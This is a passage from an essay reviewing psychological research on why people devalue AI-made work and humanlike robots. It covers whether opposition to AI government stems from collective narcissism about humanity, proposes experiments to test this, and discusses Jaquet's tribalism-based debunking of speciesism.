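AI models can also favour work labelled as human-made. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4, with labels that were sometimes true and sometimes false. The human label raised people's preference for a passage by 13.7 percentage points and the models' preference by 34.3. Because the models are not human, a motive to protect their own group does not explain their bias. Haverals thinks they absorbed it from human culture during training.

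If so, the models may have copied a reaction that began as defensiveness in people, so this is weak evidence about human motives. But people can also absorb opinions from their surroundings. Someone may look down on AI art because their friends do, without feeling threatened or having thought about what a maker contributes. A debunking argument could still apply to that person, because a fashionable opinion may not be true, but the argument would not involve collective narcissism.

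Familiarity with AI could weaken any of these reactions. Xiong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, found that students rated poems and oil paintings as less creative under an AI label. The bias was smaller among students with more exposure to AI or a background in science and technology. Perhaps AI no longer alarms these students, or they know how much work a person can put into using it. Those in science and technology may also have chosen their subject because they already liked machines. The 16 writing experiments showed no consistent difference between people who knew AI tools well and those who did not, so the result may be specific to these students or to how the researchers measured exposure.

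### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Three kinds of experiment would help distinguish a defence of human status from the other explanations. The table shows the effect each explanation predicts on the gap between human-labelled and other work.

| Change to the experiment | People defend human status | People apply the belief that only humans create | People value a maker's experience and effort |
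|---|---|---|---|
| Praise human kindness before the ratings | Gap shrinks | No change | No change |
| Report that AI has outdone people at geometry | Gap grows | Little change | No change |
| Credit the picture to an extraterrestrial who felt deeply and worked for months | Gap remains | Gap remains for creativity | Gap mostly disappears |

No published experiment seems to have tested whether affirming human worth beforehand removes the bias. Such an experiment would have to praise humans for something other than creativity, because praising human art could strengthen the belief that only humans create. Luke and Maio's positive images of humankind might be suitable. If the bias shrank mainly among people high in collective narcissism, that would be good evidence that some devaluation of AI art is defensive. If the praise made people feel better about humanity but the bias did not shrink at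 all, the defensive explanation would be doubtful.

The extraterrestrial would be useful because AI differs from human artists in two ways. It is not human, and most people think it feels nothing. An alien painter who suffered for its art would differ only in not being human.

### From a picture to a government

Even clear results from these experiments would not settle why people oppose handing control to AI, because participants lose nothing by rating an AI-made picture highly. Malecki and colleagues cite research in which people felt most threatened by AI that made potentially life-changing decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. Someone who feels no threat from a picture might therefore feel considerably threatened by an AI government, so the art experiments could underestimate how defensive people are about giving AI control.

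The reasons for valuing a human maker may not apply to government either. A poem may be better because it came from someone's grief, but a tax code is not obviously better because its drafters worked hard on it. Voters might prefer human rulers for a related reason, that they share voters' lives and have to live under the laws they pass, but none of the label experiments measured that preference. The finding about scientific ideas suggests that some people who want human painters would be content with AI advice on practical matters.

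Label experiments also depend on the picture being the same whoever made it. For government, assuming that the result is the same whoever decides takes the disputed point for granted. If citizens in one city vote for a new hospital and an AI orders an identical one in another, the buildings are the same but only the first city has governed itself. Anil's objection to AI authorship of the future is about that difference, and he could hold it even if he rated every AI picture as highly as a human one.

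## Experiments with robots that seem to have human capacities

The art experiments left it unclear whether people rate AI lower because it is not human or because they think it feels nothing. To separate these explanations, researchers have asked people to imagine robots that can do everything a person can. People still treat such robots as less than human, and in one experiment they judged that a robot understood less after reading that its work would kill it. Other experiments suggest that people may respond to capable machines by revising their idea of what makes humans special. However, much of the threat people see in AI concerns jobs, safety and control, and worry about those is not defensive in the way collective narcissism is.

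### One photograph, two descriptions

In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) report six experiments on robots they call perfectly humanlike. They use "anti-robot speciesism" to mean treating a robot differently because it does not belong to the human species, even if its skills and appearance match a person's. No such robots exist, so the researchers showed some participants a photograph of a real person and told them it was an advanced robot. Others saw the photograph and were told truthfully that it showed a person, and a third group saw a present-day robot.

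The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10 in the first two experiments, which had 204 and 301 participants.

| Rating | Person, truthfully described | Person, described as a robot | Existing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort interacting with it | 7.01 | 5.67 | 4.30 |
| Comfort shopping at a pharmacy where it works | 9.11 | 5.35 | 3.92 |
| Has consciousness and a soul (pharmacy experiment) | 8.60 | 1.68 | 0.90 |

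De Freitas and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 201 people, to find the reason. Participants read that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", yet rated them 1.72 for consciousness, soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for a human. They also rated the robots 0.95 for being living organisms. These two ratings statistically accounted for participants' lower opinion of a shop with a robot assistant. The researchers concluded that people deny robots human qualities because robots are not biological.

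"Deny" may be too strong. The description explained that the robots would look, move, talk and work like people, but did not mention whether they would feel anything. A participant could believe all of it and still think, as some philosophers do, that such robots would feel nothing. The question about living organisms also partly checks whether participants noticed that they were reading about a robot. As with the art labels, people may have been applying a belief they already held.

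A later experiment was designed to detect a motive. Two days before the main survey, participants completed a version of the Speciesism Scale with "robots" in place of "animals". Of the 610 people in the final sample, the 65 per cent with higher scores rated a shop 1.27 points lower when its assistant was a robot. The rest showed no reliable difference. But the adapted scale includes the statement that humans should always have the right to use robots however they want, and people who think robots are mindless machines would agree with that whatever they felt about their own species. Piazza's complaint about the original scale applies here too, because the score partly measures attitudes to robots.

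Another group in that experiment rated the assistant believing it was human, before learning that it was a robot. They then rated the shop about as low (5.53) as people who had known from the start (5.67), while people who saw a human assistant gave it 6.44. Having first accepted the assistant as a person did not raise their ratings of the shop, though resentment at being tricked may have lowered some of them.

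### Robots that die in mines

The last experiment, which the researchers preregistered, provides the best evidence that people deny robots a mind because it suits them. All 519 participants read about a robot that was physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and watched a video in which it introduced itself. One group read little more than that. A second group read that the robots wear out over time and eventually die. A third read that the robots work in radioactive mines, where radiation leads to "a premature and inevitable death".

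Participants then rated, out of 100, how well the robot could understand that it was being harmed. The average was 47 in the first group, 49 in the second and 40 in the third, which had read about the mines. Moral concern for the robot was 51, 49 and 35 respectively. The three descriptions gave the robot the same mind and differed only in its use and fate. Because the second group had also read about the robot's death, the mention of death alone does not explain the result. De Freitas and colleagues compare this result to research on meat, in which people thought kangaroos less able to suffer when the researchers called them food animals.

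Perceived understanding fell slightly, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Some readers may have assumed, despite the description, that engineers would not give a mining robot the ability to understand its own death. The researchers estimated that lower perceived understanding accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the drop in moral concern. Some of the rest may have come from readers thinking that people might have to go into the mines if robots did not.

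If people did persuade themselves that a robot has no mind, that would support a debunking argument, because a robot's usefulness is not evidence of what it understands. But the motive is convenience. A mine owner who thinks poorly of the human race has as much reason to believe that his robots understand nothing as Ruth would in his place, so collective narcissism is not needed to explain the result. The result is also more relevant to how people treat AI than to whether AI should govern, since an AI in government is not somebody's expendable labour.

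### When agency stops seeming special

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions*, traced people's unease about very humanlike robots to distinctiveness threat. When the line between humans and machines blurs, people can defend it, for instance by insisting that robots have no souls, or draw it somewhere else.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found signs of the second response in three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. They studied agency, which here means the capacity to think, plan, communicate and act. Psychologists contrast it with experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger and fear.

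In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, and 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little. Another 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning and thought, on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 after the text about high agency, 5.20 after the text about low agency and 5.01 with no text.

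The second experiment, with 350 people, also measured distinctiveness threat, which averaged 5.10 out of 7 after the text about high agency and 4.09 after the text about low agency. Participants rated agency as 0.42 points less essential to humans after the high-agency text than after the low-agency text, while their ratings of experience did not reliably change. Each extra point of threat was associated with an agency rating 0.08 points lower, so the one-point rise in threat statistically accounted for only about a fifth of the 0.42-point difference.

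In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to change the threat directly by telling 330 people either that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency or that it was not. The first group again rated agency as less essential to humans, but which text people read explained only 1.4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

The researchers interpret this as social creativity, social identity theory's term for switching to a more flattering comparison. A less defensive explanation is also possible, because the scale sets humans against robots. Somebody who has just learned that robots can plan may move towards the middle because planning now seems essential to robots too, without thinking it any less essential to people. All the averages in the first experiment were still on the human side of 4. The questions about threat are also mildly worded. One asks whether robots are blurring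 the boundary between humans and machines, and an engineer who was delighted by this could strongly agree. The third experiment increased threat by telling people what robots can do, so it didn't change threat alone.

Earlier studies that Xu and colleagues cite found instead that people gave the threatened abilities the same importance as before but put more weight on other human qualities. Either way, agency would be less important relative to feeling.

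If people do change which capacities they consider essential to being human in this way, it complicates the claim that a secure attachment to human agency survives debunking, which assumes that people's regard for agency stays constant while they examine its origins. Someone who values agency because it sets humans apart may value it less as machines acquire it. Ruth might decide that the capacity to love, rather than to make decisions, is what matters about being human. She would keep her pride but lose one of her reasons for opposing a handover. Acceptance of AI government could then also have a defensive origin, and a supporter who tries to debunk Ruth's resistance would have to consider whether some of his allies had accepted it to protect their pride.

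This is less of a problem for Anil's view, because the agency in these experiments is a set of abilities, and he cares about who has the final say. A defendant can have a lawyer who understands the law far better than she does and still decide for herself how to plead. The experiments did not test whether learning about capable robots changed anyone's mind about who should decide.

### Belief in human uniqueness and unease about AI

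Reactions to a capable robot may also depend on people's earlier beliefs about robots. *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) describes a questionnaire for measuring these beliefs, built in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. The final version has five statements, each beginning "Even if ultrasophisticated". According to these, a robot will never feel the same emotions as a human, use language in the same way, have consciousness or have morality, and it will always be a mechanical imitation.

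Most participants leaned towards believing in human uniqueness, with averages of about 5 out of 7. Those who believed in it more strongly had less favourable attitudes to robots with human traits (−.50) and rated a robot they saw on video as less warm (−.34), though not reliably less competent. In one study, 30 people watched a lifelike android and 30 watched a plainly mechanical robot. Belief in human uniqueness correlated at .49 with feelings such as fear and disgust towards the android, but at only .15 towards the mechanical robot. These figures are imprecise because the groups were small, but they suggest that the belief matters most when a machine looks human.

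The scale does not measure defensiveness. It has no statement about pride in humanity or about recognition, and a priest and a neuroscientist could give the same answers for unrelated reasons. Among 100 people, those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were also more inclined to see things from other people's point of view (a correlation of .31). Giger and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that we understand others by starting from our own experience, which is little help in imagining what it is like to be a robot. If they are right, some people believe in human uniqueness because they have tried and failed to imagine a robot's inner life, which is a questionable reason but one unrelated to wounded pride.

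Feelings about AI seem to matter more than belief in human uniqueness when people decide whether to work with it. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, surveyed 296 students in Poland. They measured attitudes with four statements, including one that AI would support the student's professional work and one that the student had no moral objection to using it there. Favourable attitudes correlated at −.56 with anxiety about interacting with AI, −.44 with unease about humanlike AI and −.23 with belief in human uniqueness.

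Even that 5 per cent may belong to anxiety, because belief in uniqueness and anxiety about interaction correlated at .495. The method used earlier for the collective narcissism surveys gives the weight of belief in uniqueness among students who are equally anxious:

(−.225 − (−.562 × .495)) ÷ (1 − .495²) = .053 ÷ .755 = .07

The partial correlation is close to zero and slightly positive. Among equally anxious students, those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were no less willing to work with AI. But the belief might make some students anxious, in which case holding anxiety constant hides its effect. Anxiety about interacting with AI is also close in meaning to not wanting it as a colleague, which would raise the correlation between the two.

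The survey cannot show how fear for jobs compares with either, because the researchers dropped their statements about AI replacing workers from the final scale. The answers to those statements did not fit with the rest.

### Autonomy and sentience

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly which features make AI seem threatening. It compares autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 American adults read about a fictional assistant called Corion. When a breeze cooled the room, the autonomous Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations, while the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure.

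Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for instance to future generations, and how far they supported bans on advanced AI.

| Participants | What the description varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | Autonomy | Higher with autonomy | No reliable change |
| 256 | Sentience | Higher with sentience | Higher with sentience |
| 741 | Both, independently | Higher with autonomy only | Lower with sentience |
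| 1,451 | Both, independently | Higher with autonomy only | No reliable change |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time it was tested, while sentience did so only in the experiment that gave no information about autonomy. Readers of that experiment seem to have assumed that a sentient Corion was also autonomous, because they rated it about 37 points higher for autonomy, out of 100, than a Corion that felt nothing. People were apparently worried about what a machine might do by itself, rather than about whether it had feelings.

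That fits poorly with an explanation based on distinctiveness. People generally think that robots can plan better than they can feel, so a machine with feelings challenges a difference that many still regard as secure. If people perceived harm because they feared for human distinctiveness, the sentient Corion should have alarmed them at least as much as the autonomous one. However, Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not separate threats to human identity from threats to people's interests, so they may have missed some distinctiveness threat. The effects were also small. In the largest experiment, autonomy explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation in perceived harm, and it did not increase support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it.

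Robots that seem autonomous may provoke both kinds of threat. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) measured the two separately and found that people who believed robots were autonomous saw more threat both to human uniqueness and to human jobs, resources and safety.

### Distinctiveness, jobs and control

Psychologists call threats to safety and material interests "realistic" and threats to identity and values "symbolic". One experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. The researchers showed 200 people a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Participants then answered questions about an existing humanoid robot on scales from 0 to 10.

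| Rating | After "robots cannot have minds" | After "robots can have minds" |
|---|---|---|
| Robots could one day have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a shop with this kind of robot | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Interest in it as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Threat to human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |

People who heard the case for robot minds saw more threat to human distinctiveness, yet they were also more comfortable with the robot. Seeing less of a difference between humans and robots is therefore not enough to make people hostile. The videos made no reliable difference to the perceived threat to jobs or safety. Both groups rated the threat to jobs higher than the threats to safety and human distinctiveness.

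Fear of losing a job is not defensive in the narcissistic sense. A translator who opposes AI because she expects to lose her income is not asking anyone to admire humanity, and praise for human genius would not reassure her. The same is true of someone who worries that nobody could switch off a powerful machine. Either fear may be exaggerated, but evidence about wages or safety can correct it. Debunking either fear would require showing that it does not respond to the danger at all, which is different from exposing a need for recognition.

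Distinctiveness threat is closer to collective narcissism but still differs from it. Someone who wants to know whether the voice on the telephone belongs to a person cares about the line between humans and machines, but need not think that humans are exceptional or underappreciated.

In practice the two kinds of threat overlap. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats job insecurity as a form of identity threat, since work is part of how many people see themselves. A translator, for example, may mourn the loss of her craft as well as her salary. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) reports that surveys tend to find both kinds of threat in the same people. It varied the two independently in a computer simulation, where symbolic threat could drive hostility when material danger was low but became secondary once the agents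 perceived a realistic threat. Simulated agents are weak evidence about people, so a similar experiment with human participants would be useful.

Threat to identity can have a measurable but very small effect on people's intention to use AI. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, a study of psychology staff in Britain's health service, adding threat to professional identity to a model that already included usefulness and other predictors raised the explained variation in intention to use AI from 78.3 to 78.7 per cent. However, the study concerned professional identity, and a person might care more about being human than about being a psychologist.

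The threat to control matters most for AI authorship of the future, and it can remain when the other material threats have gone. If engineers could prove that a governing AI was safe and would make everybody richer, the translator might drop her objection. Ruth would still feel insulted, and Anil would still object that people no longer decided how they lived. A questionnaire about jobs and safety would not measure Ruth's or Anil's remaining objection, and one about the blurring of humans and machines would not distinguish between the two.

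## A 2026 experiment on collective narcissism and AI, and the study still to be done

Only one published study seems to have related the Collective Narcissism Scale to AI, and it measured Americans' collective narcissism about their nation. High scorers were slightly harder for a chatbot to persuade, whichever country they thought the chatbot came from. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used the scale with humanity as the in-group. So nobody has directly tested whether people like Ruth and people like Anil oppose AI for different reasons, although a fairly ordinary experiment could.

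### One chatbot with two nationalities

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, asked whether people resist an AI's arguments when they believe a rival country made the AI. In April 2026 they recruited American adults online, matched to the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 403. Each participant rated one statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. The statement was either political (some government surveillance is necessary for national security) or non-political (social media makes people stupid).

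Participants then completed the Collective Narcissism Scale with their national group in mind. Next, 181 of them read about "DiscoveryAI", supposedly from an American company, and 222 read about "ZhengheAI", supposedly from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. After three rounds of typed debate, participants rated the statement again.

The average score rose from 25.4 to 35.8, with higher numbers meaning closer to the AI's side. The nationality label did not reliably affect this change. Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese model's intentions a little less (d = 0.26), though they thought it just as competent. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and these were spread evenly between the two labels.

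Liu and colleagues had predicted that collective narcissists would especially resist the Chinese model. That was reasonable, since collective narcissists in the earlier experiments had retaliated against the critic's group and mostly left others alone. Instead, people who scored high on collective narcissism changed their minds less whichever model they debated. This unpredicted effect was small, equivalent to a correlation of about −.11 between collective narcissism and attitude change (p = .028). The evidence against the predicted pattern was stronger, favouring no special resistance to the Chinese model by about 20 to 1.

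### Stubbornness or hostility to a machine

Liu and colleagues suggest that collective narcissists may defend their beliefs against anyone who tries to change them. They speculate that individual narcissism is responsible, because narcissistic people are less open to changing their opinions and often score higher on collective narcissism. But they did not measure individual narcissism, and *A Small Price to Pay*, a paper on national narcissism, describes the correlation between the two traits as only weak to moderate. Among the British students in the original research it was .27. If that figure held here and individual narcissism fully explained the result, individual narcissism would have to correlate at about −.41 with attitude change (−.11 ÷ .27), which would be a large correlation for a personality trait.

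Another explanation is that these participants were resisting AI. Everyone debated a machine, so people who wanted to defend humans against machines would have resisted both models equally. Golec de Zavala and Keenan (2023), in *Collective narcissism and the clash of advantaged and disadvantaged groups*, report that people who are narcissistic about one of their groups tend to be narcissistic about others, such as their religion or gender. National narcissists might therefore be narcissistic about humanity as well, but people who were simply stubborn would have produced the same result. A third group that debated a person would have helped to separate the two explanations.

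The data on trust might help too. Collective narcissism accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in how much participants trusted the AI's intentions, and much less of the variation in attitude change. But Liu and colleagues do not report whether high scorers trusted the AI more or less. If they trusted it more, hostility to machines would be a poor explanation for their resistance.

The experiment also had no group that answered twice without a debate. Everyone started on the opposite side from the AI, so careless second answers would on average have moved towards it, and high scorers may just have answered more consistently. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole change, since participants made roughly three times as many explicit concessions in the later rounds as in the first.

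Even if high scorers were resisting AI as such, the experiment measured changes of opinion about surveillance or social media. Anil could let a chatbot change his mind about social media and still refuse to let it govern the country.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring a defence of the species. In ten studies, the belief that AI can gain only at humans' expense made people more averse to AI, because it made AI seem a greater threat to human identity. People responded by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. Golec de Zavala and Keenan associate collective narcissism with the same zero-sum view of relations between groups. But a translator losing work to AI may also hold that view, and she may be right. Wang mentions no measure of collective narcissism in the conference abstract.

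### Rewriting the scale for humanity

*Their own worst enemy?*, another paper on collective narcissism, reports that researchers have already adapted the scale to groups as varied as sports teams and extremist organisations. Adapting it to humanity only requires changing the noun, but the new statements are harder to interpret. The table gives shortened versions of three of them.

| Original statement | Version for humanity | Difficulty |
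|---|---|---|
| My group deserves special treatment | Humanity deserves special treatment | People who rank humans above animals can agree without any grievance |
| Few people fully understand my group's importance | Few people fully understand humanity's importance | The people who fail to understand are human themselves |
| Other groups should be quicker to recognise my group's authority | Others should be quicker to recognise humanity's authority | It is unclear who the others are |

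Animals are one possible answer to the last difficulty, but they have no opinion of human greatness. Respondents who thought of animals would probably answer according to how highly they rank humans, so the scale would mostly duplicate the measure of human supremacy beliefs.

AI systems can produce sentences that belittle people. People dispute whether these sentences express an opinion, but that may not matter, because collective narcissism requires only that someone feels slighted. Golec de Zavala and Keenan write that collective narcissists invent enemies when they face no obvious threat, so Ruth might well take offence at a machine that has no opinion of her.

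Researchers might describe an imaginary alien civilisation that ranks human art and science near the bottom of the galaxy. This would criticise humanity without threatening anyone's job. But few people resent beings they believe to be fictional, so a calm response would not show that a respondent was secure.

The most plausible offenders are humans who welcome AI successors, some of whom publish their views. They belong to the group they supposedly insult, which seemed earlier to be a problem for applying the idea to Ruth, but research on nations offers a precedent. Golec de Zavala and Keenan review studies that link national collective narcissism to prejudice against fellow citizens, including ethnic and sexual minorities, and describe populists who set "the people" against a disloyal elite. Ruth could similarly regard AI engineers as disloyal to humanity.

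But naming these people in the scale would expose it to Piazza's objection to the Speciesism Scale, because anyone angry with them almost certainly opposes AI successors already. It would be better to leave "others" undefined and ask respondents afterwards whom they had in mind.

Their complaint might also be justified. If some engineers hold humanity in contempt, noticing it is not defensive. Golec de Zavala and Keenan discuss a similar worry about disadvantaged groups, whose members may accurately report that others fail to recognise them. They reply that collective narcissists want their group to be recognised as better than others, not as equal. A version for humanity would therefore need to include demands for superior status as well as complaints of disrespect.

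Liu and colleagues' data suggest that these two parts can vary separately. The nine items did not fit well as a measure of a single attitude. After the researchers dropped the reversed item, the rest formed two clusters of four, one about authority and special treatment and the other about criticism and lack of recognition. The separation could be greater when the group is humanity. The bishop who is certain that humans stand above every other creature would score high on the first cluster and low on the second, while Ruth would score high on both, a difference that a single total could hide.

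Some people who welcome AI successors may be narcissistic about humanity, and might see a galaxy run by machines as the monument our species deserves. *A Small Price to Pay* reports that national narcissism predicts readiness to sacrifice members of the group to defend its image, and *Their own worst enemy?* reports that collective narcissists are willing to conspire against their own group. So people who care about humanity's glory may not want to keep humans in charge. A researcher who found no overall link between collective narcissism and opposition to AI would need to check whether some high scorers saw AI as a rival and others saw it as humanity's greatest achievement.

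### A direct test

A direct test would need two sessions. In the first, participants would complete the adapted scale, the Human Supremacy Beliefs Scale and a measure of in-group satisfaction with humanity. They would also answer a questionnaire on individual narcissism, to test Liu and colleagues' explanation. The researchers should measure these attitudes before mentioning AI, because reminders of robot workers can strengthen people's sense of common humanity, as Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) found in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*

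If the researchers measured secure identification only through in-group satisfaction, it would again be a statistical remainder. *Opposite associations of collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction with intergroup aggression* describes that remainder as independent of outside recognition, but the researchers could ask about this directly, with a statement such as "I would value being human just as much if nobody admired humans".

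A week later, participants would read one of two texts by the head of an invented AI company. Both would describe the same advances in medicine and mathematics. In the image-threat version, he would add that humans were only ever a rough draft of intelligence. In the control version, he would add a description of the company's new offices. Because both groups would learn the same facts about what AI can do, any difference between them should come from the insult.

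The researchers could also test whether a threat increases collective narcissism about humanity. Golec de Zavala and Keenan report that Poles became more narcissistic about Poland when others mistook Poles for Russians, and *A Case of Mistaken Identity* describes experiments on this kind of error. The equivalent for humanity might be telling participants that a computer program had classified their writing as machine-made. These participants would have to complete the adapted scale afterwards.

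The study would then need to measure attitudes to works and attitudes to the future separately. Participants would rate the same short story under a human or an AI label. They would also decide whether an AI should have the final say over the national budget and the courts, assuming that it governed at least as well as people and that voters could not take the power back. The study might draw further questions from existing research. PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* mentions a 2026 study of how willing people in different countries are to delegate socially important roles to AI. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, examined how 159 people felt about AI surpassing humans, though someone can dread that without having a view about who should govern.

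Participants should also say whether they would give the same irrevocable power to an unelected council of human experts. Ruth might accept the council, since humans would keep the credit. Anil would object for much the same reason he objects to the AI. A person who rejects both may care about self-government or may just dislike change, but wounded pride in humanity would not explain why they reject the council.

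Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 394 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small interaction between collective narcissism and the label. An interaction that explained half as much of the variation would require about twice as many participants.

### Results that would support or defeat the distinction

The table shows three possible results for opposition to AI authorship of the future. All of its correlations are invented. Each result assumes a correlation of .50 between collective narcissism about humanity and secure identification with it, which is within the range of .31 to .63 that *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Are Associated With Different Emotional Profiles* reports for collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction in other groups. The weights are calculated from the correlations by the same method as for the surveys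 of national feeling.

| Invented result | Text | Narcissism and opposition | Secure identification and opposition | Weight of narcissism | Weight of secure identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Control | .30 | .30 | .20 | .20 |
| A | Image threat | .50 | .40 | .40 | .20 |
| B | Control | .30 | .30 | .20 | .20 |
| B | Image threat | .45 | .45 | .30 | .30 |
| C | Control | .20 | .10 | .20 | .00 |
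| C | Image threat | .40 | .20 | .40 | .00 |

Result A would support the distinction. Both attachments predict opposition to AI government, but the insult strengthens the link only for collective narcissism. The simple correlation for secure identification also rises from .30 to .40, only because people who identify securely with humanity tend to be somewhat narcissistic about it too.

Result B would count against the distinction. If the insult strengthened both links equally, the attachment researchers had called secure would also depend on humanity's image.

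In result C, secure identification does not independently predict opposition to AI government. People who score high on it oppose AI government slightly more than others, but only to the extent that they are also narcissistic about humanity. Someone like Anil might still exist, but his attachment to humanity would not explain his vote. A researcher who looked only at the simple correlations might miss this, because all of them are positive.

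Human supremacy beliefs could also blur the distinction. Suppose they correlated at .60 with collective narcissism and at .50 with opposition, while collective narcissism correlated at .30 with opposition. With both as predictors of opposition, collective narcissism would have a weight of zero (.30 − .60 × .50 = 0). Once researchers knew how highly Ruth ranked humans, knowing about her resentment would not help them predict her opposition, and the defensive form of resistance would be hard to tell apart from a belief in human supremacy.

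The ratings of the short story would help interpret result A. If secure identification predicted opposition to AI government but not lower ratings for the AI-labelled story, that would fit Anil, who cares who decides, not who writes better. If it predicted both about equally, a general preference for one's own kind would explain this more simply, and the secure attachment would look more like tribalism.

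## François Jaquet's argument that favouring humans is debunked by its origin

A questionnaire that distinguished Ruth from Anil would still not show whether his view has a better origin than hers. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that people believe humans matter more than other animals largely because of tribalism, the tendency to favour one's own group, whatever it is. A similar argument would cast doubt on the belief that humans should direct the future, even when a person holds it without any resentment. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the belief comes from tribalism, which nobody has measured.

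### The belief and its suspected cause

Hardly anyone would farm severely disabled humans for meat, even those whose mental abilities are no greater than a pig's. Jaquet (2021), in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, takes this as evidence that people favour humans for being human, rather than for their intelligence or self-awareness. Some philosophers have since questioned whether most people are speciesists, and Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, defends the view that they are.

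Philosophers who think that humans matter more rely mainly on a strong intuition. Their opponents have the contrary intuition that a merely biological difference cannot matter morally. Jaquet hopes to settle the dispute by asking where the first intuition comes from. His argument has three steps.

1. The belief that human interests matter more than the like interests of animals comes largely from tribalism.
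2. Tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
3. So the belief is unjustified, at least to the extent that it comes from tribalism.

Like any debunking argument, this one cannot by itself show that the belief is false. It discredits the intuition that humans matter more, which leaves no competing intuition to set against the one about biological differences.

### From arbitrary groups to animals

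Jaquet follows the philosopher Édouard Machery in describing tribalism as a three-step process. People notice which groups are salient around them, sort individuals into insiders and outsiders by signs such as language or clothing, and then treat the two differently. They also come to believe they owe outsiders less.

Jaquet uses the minimal group experiments as evidence that almost any grouping can lead people to favour their own group. In the Bristol study of 1971, the boys could believe that they shared a taste in paintings with their group. In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel removed that basis by telling participants that they were dividing them at random. Participants still favoured their own group when they shared out money, and they would accept less for it if that kept the other group from getting more.

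Participants may have given their own group a little extra money without believing that its members mattered more or that the division was right. They could also tell the groups apart only by their labels, whereas people who compare a human with a hen know of many other differences.

Jaquet connects tribalism with animals by arguing that people treat animals as an out-group. Young children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals. In a British experiment, participants who matched names with suitable words linked French names such as Armand to animal words such as "wild" more often than they did English names. People also feel more empathy for an abused animal when its species is closer to humans. But someone who cared only about suffering might respond in the same way, because closer relatives tend to have more humanlike minds.

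Jaquet concludes that attitudes to animals are what we should expect if tribalism shaped them. This makes tribalism a good candidate explanation, but it doesn't fully fit the experiments with imaginary extraterrestrials called Atlans. Participants were less willing to harm an Atlan than a monkey, even though Atlans are at least as foreign as monkeys. Something besides tribalism therefore seems to lower people's regard for animals.

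### Why tribalism might mislead people

An immoral process can still produce knowledge. Jaquet's example is the Nazis' horrific experiments on hypothermia, which justified certain beliefs about it. He therefore has to show that tribalism is unreliable as well as objectionable, and he offers two reasons.

First, he argues that tribalism evolved. For at least 50,000 years, humans lived in tribes of a few thousand people, too many for all of them to know one another. This favoured a psychology that helped people recognise and trust members they had never met. Tribalism appears all over the world and even in infants, which suggests that people do not simply learn it from their parents. Natural selection favours whatever helps people spread their genes. A belief that outsiders matter less could do that whether or not it was true, so it would be true only by accident.

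Second, tribalism produces many false beliefs. In one study, equally good job applications received 50 per cent more invitations to interview when they had typically white names than when they had Black-sounding names. Basketball referees, both Black and white, tended to call more fouls on players of the other race. Jaquet thinks tribalism produces both such misjudgments and the moral belief that other races matter less. He acknowledges that the moral belief is harder to study, because few people will admit to it. This reason does not depend on any view about evolution and morality, so it may persuade readers who reject the first.

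The argument depends on the balance of true and false beliefs, since a process that produces many false ones might produce even more true ones. Jaquet finds it unclear that tribalism produces many true moral beliefs. He attributes the apparent exceptions, beliefs about duties to family and friends, to other evolved tendencies, such as favouring kin and returning favours. Duties to compatriots are a harder case for him. In *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, Jaquet (2023) allows that citizens might owe one another something extra because of their political relationships. If they do, tribalism may have led many people to at least one true belief.

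### The worry that the argument proves too much

The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief should first rule out a similar influence on their own. This is a problem for Jaquet because the human capacity for moral judgement may itself have evolved, and it must have produced many false beliefs, given how much people disagree about morality. If those facts discredit the belief that humans matter more, they also seem to discredit the belief that speciesism is wrong.

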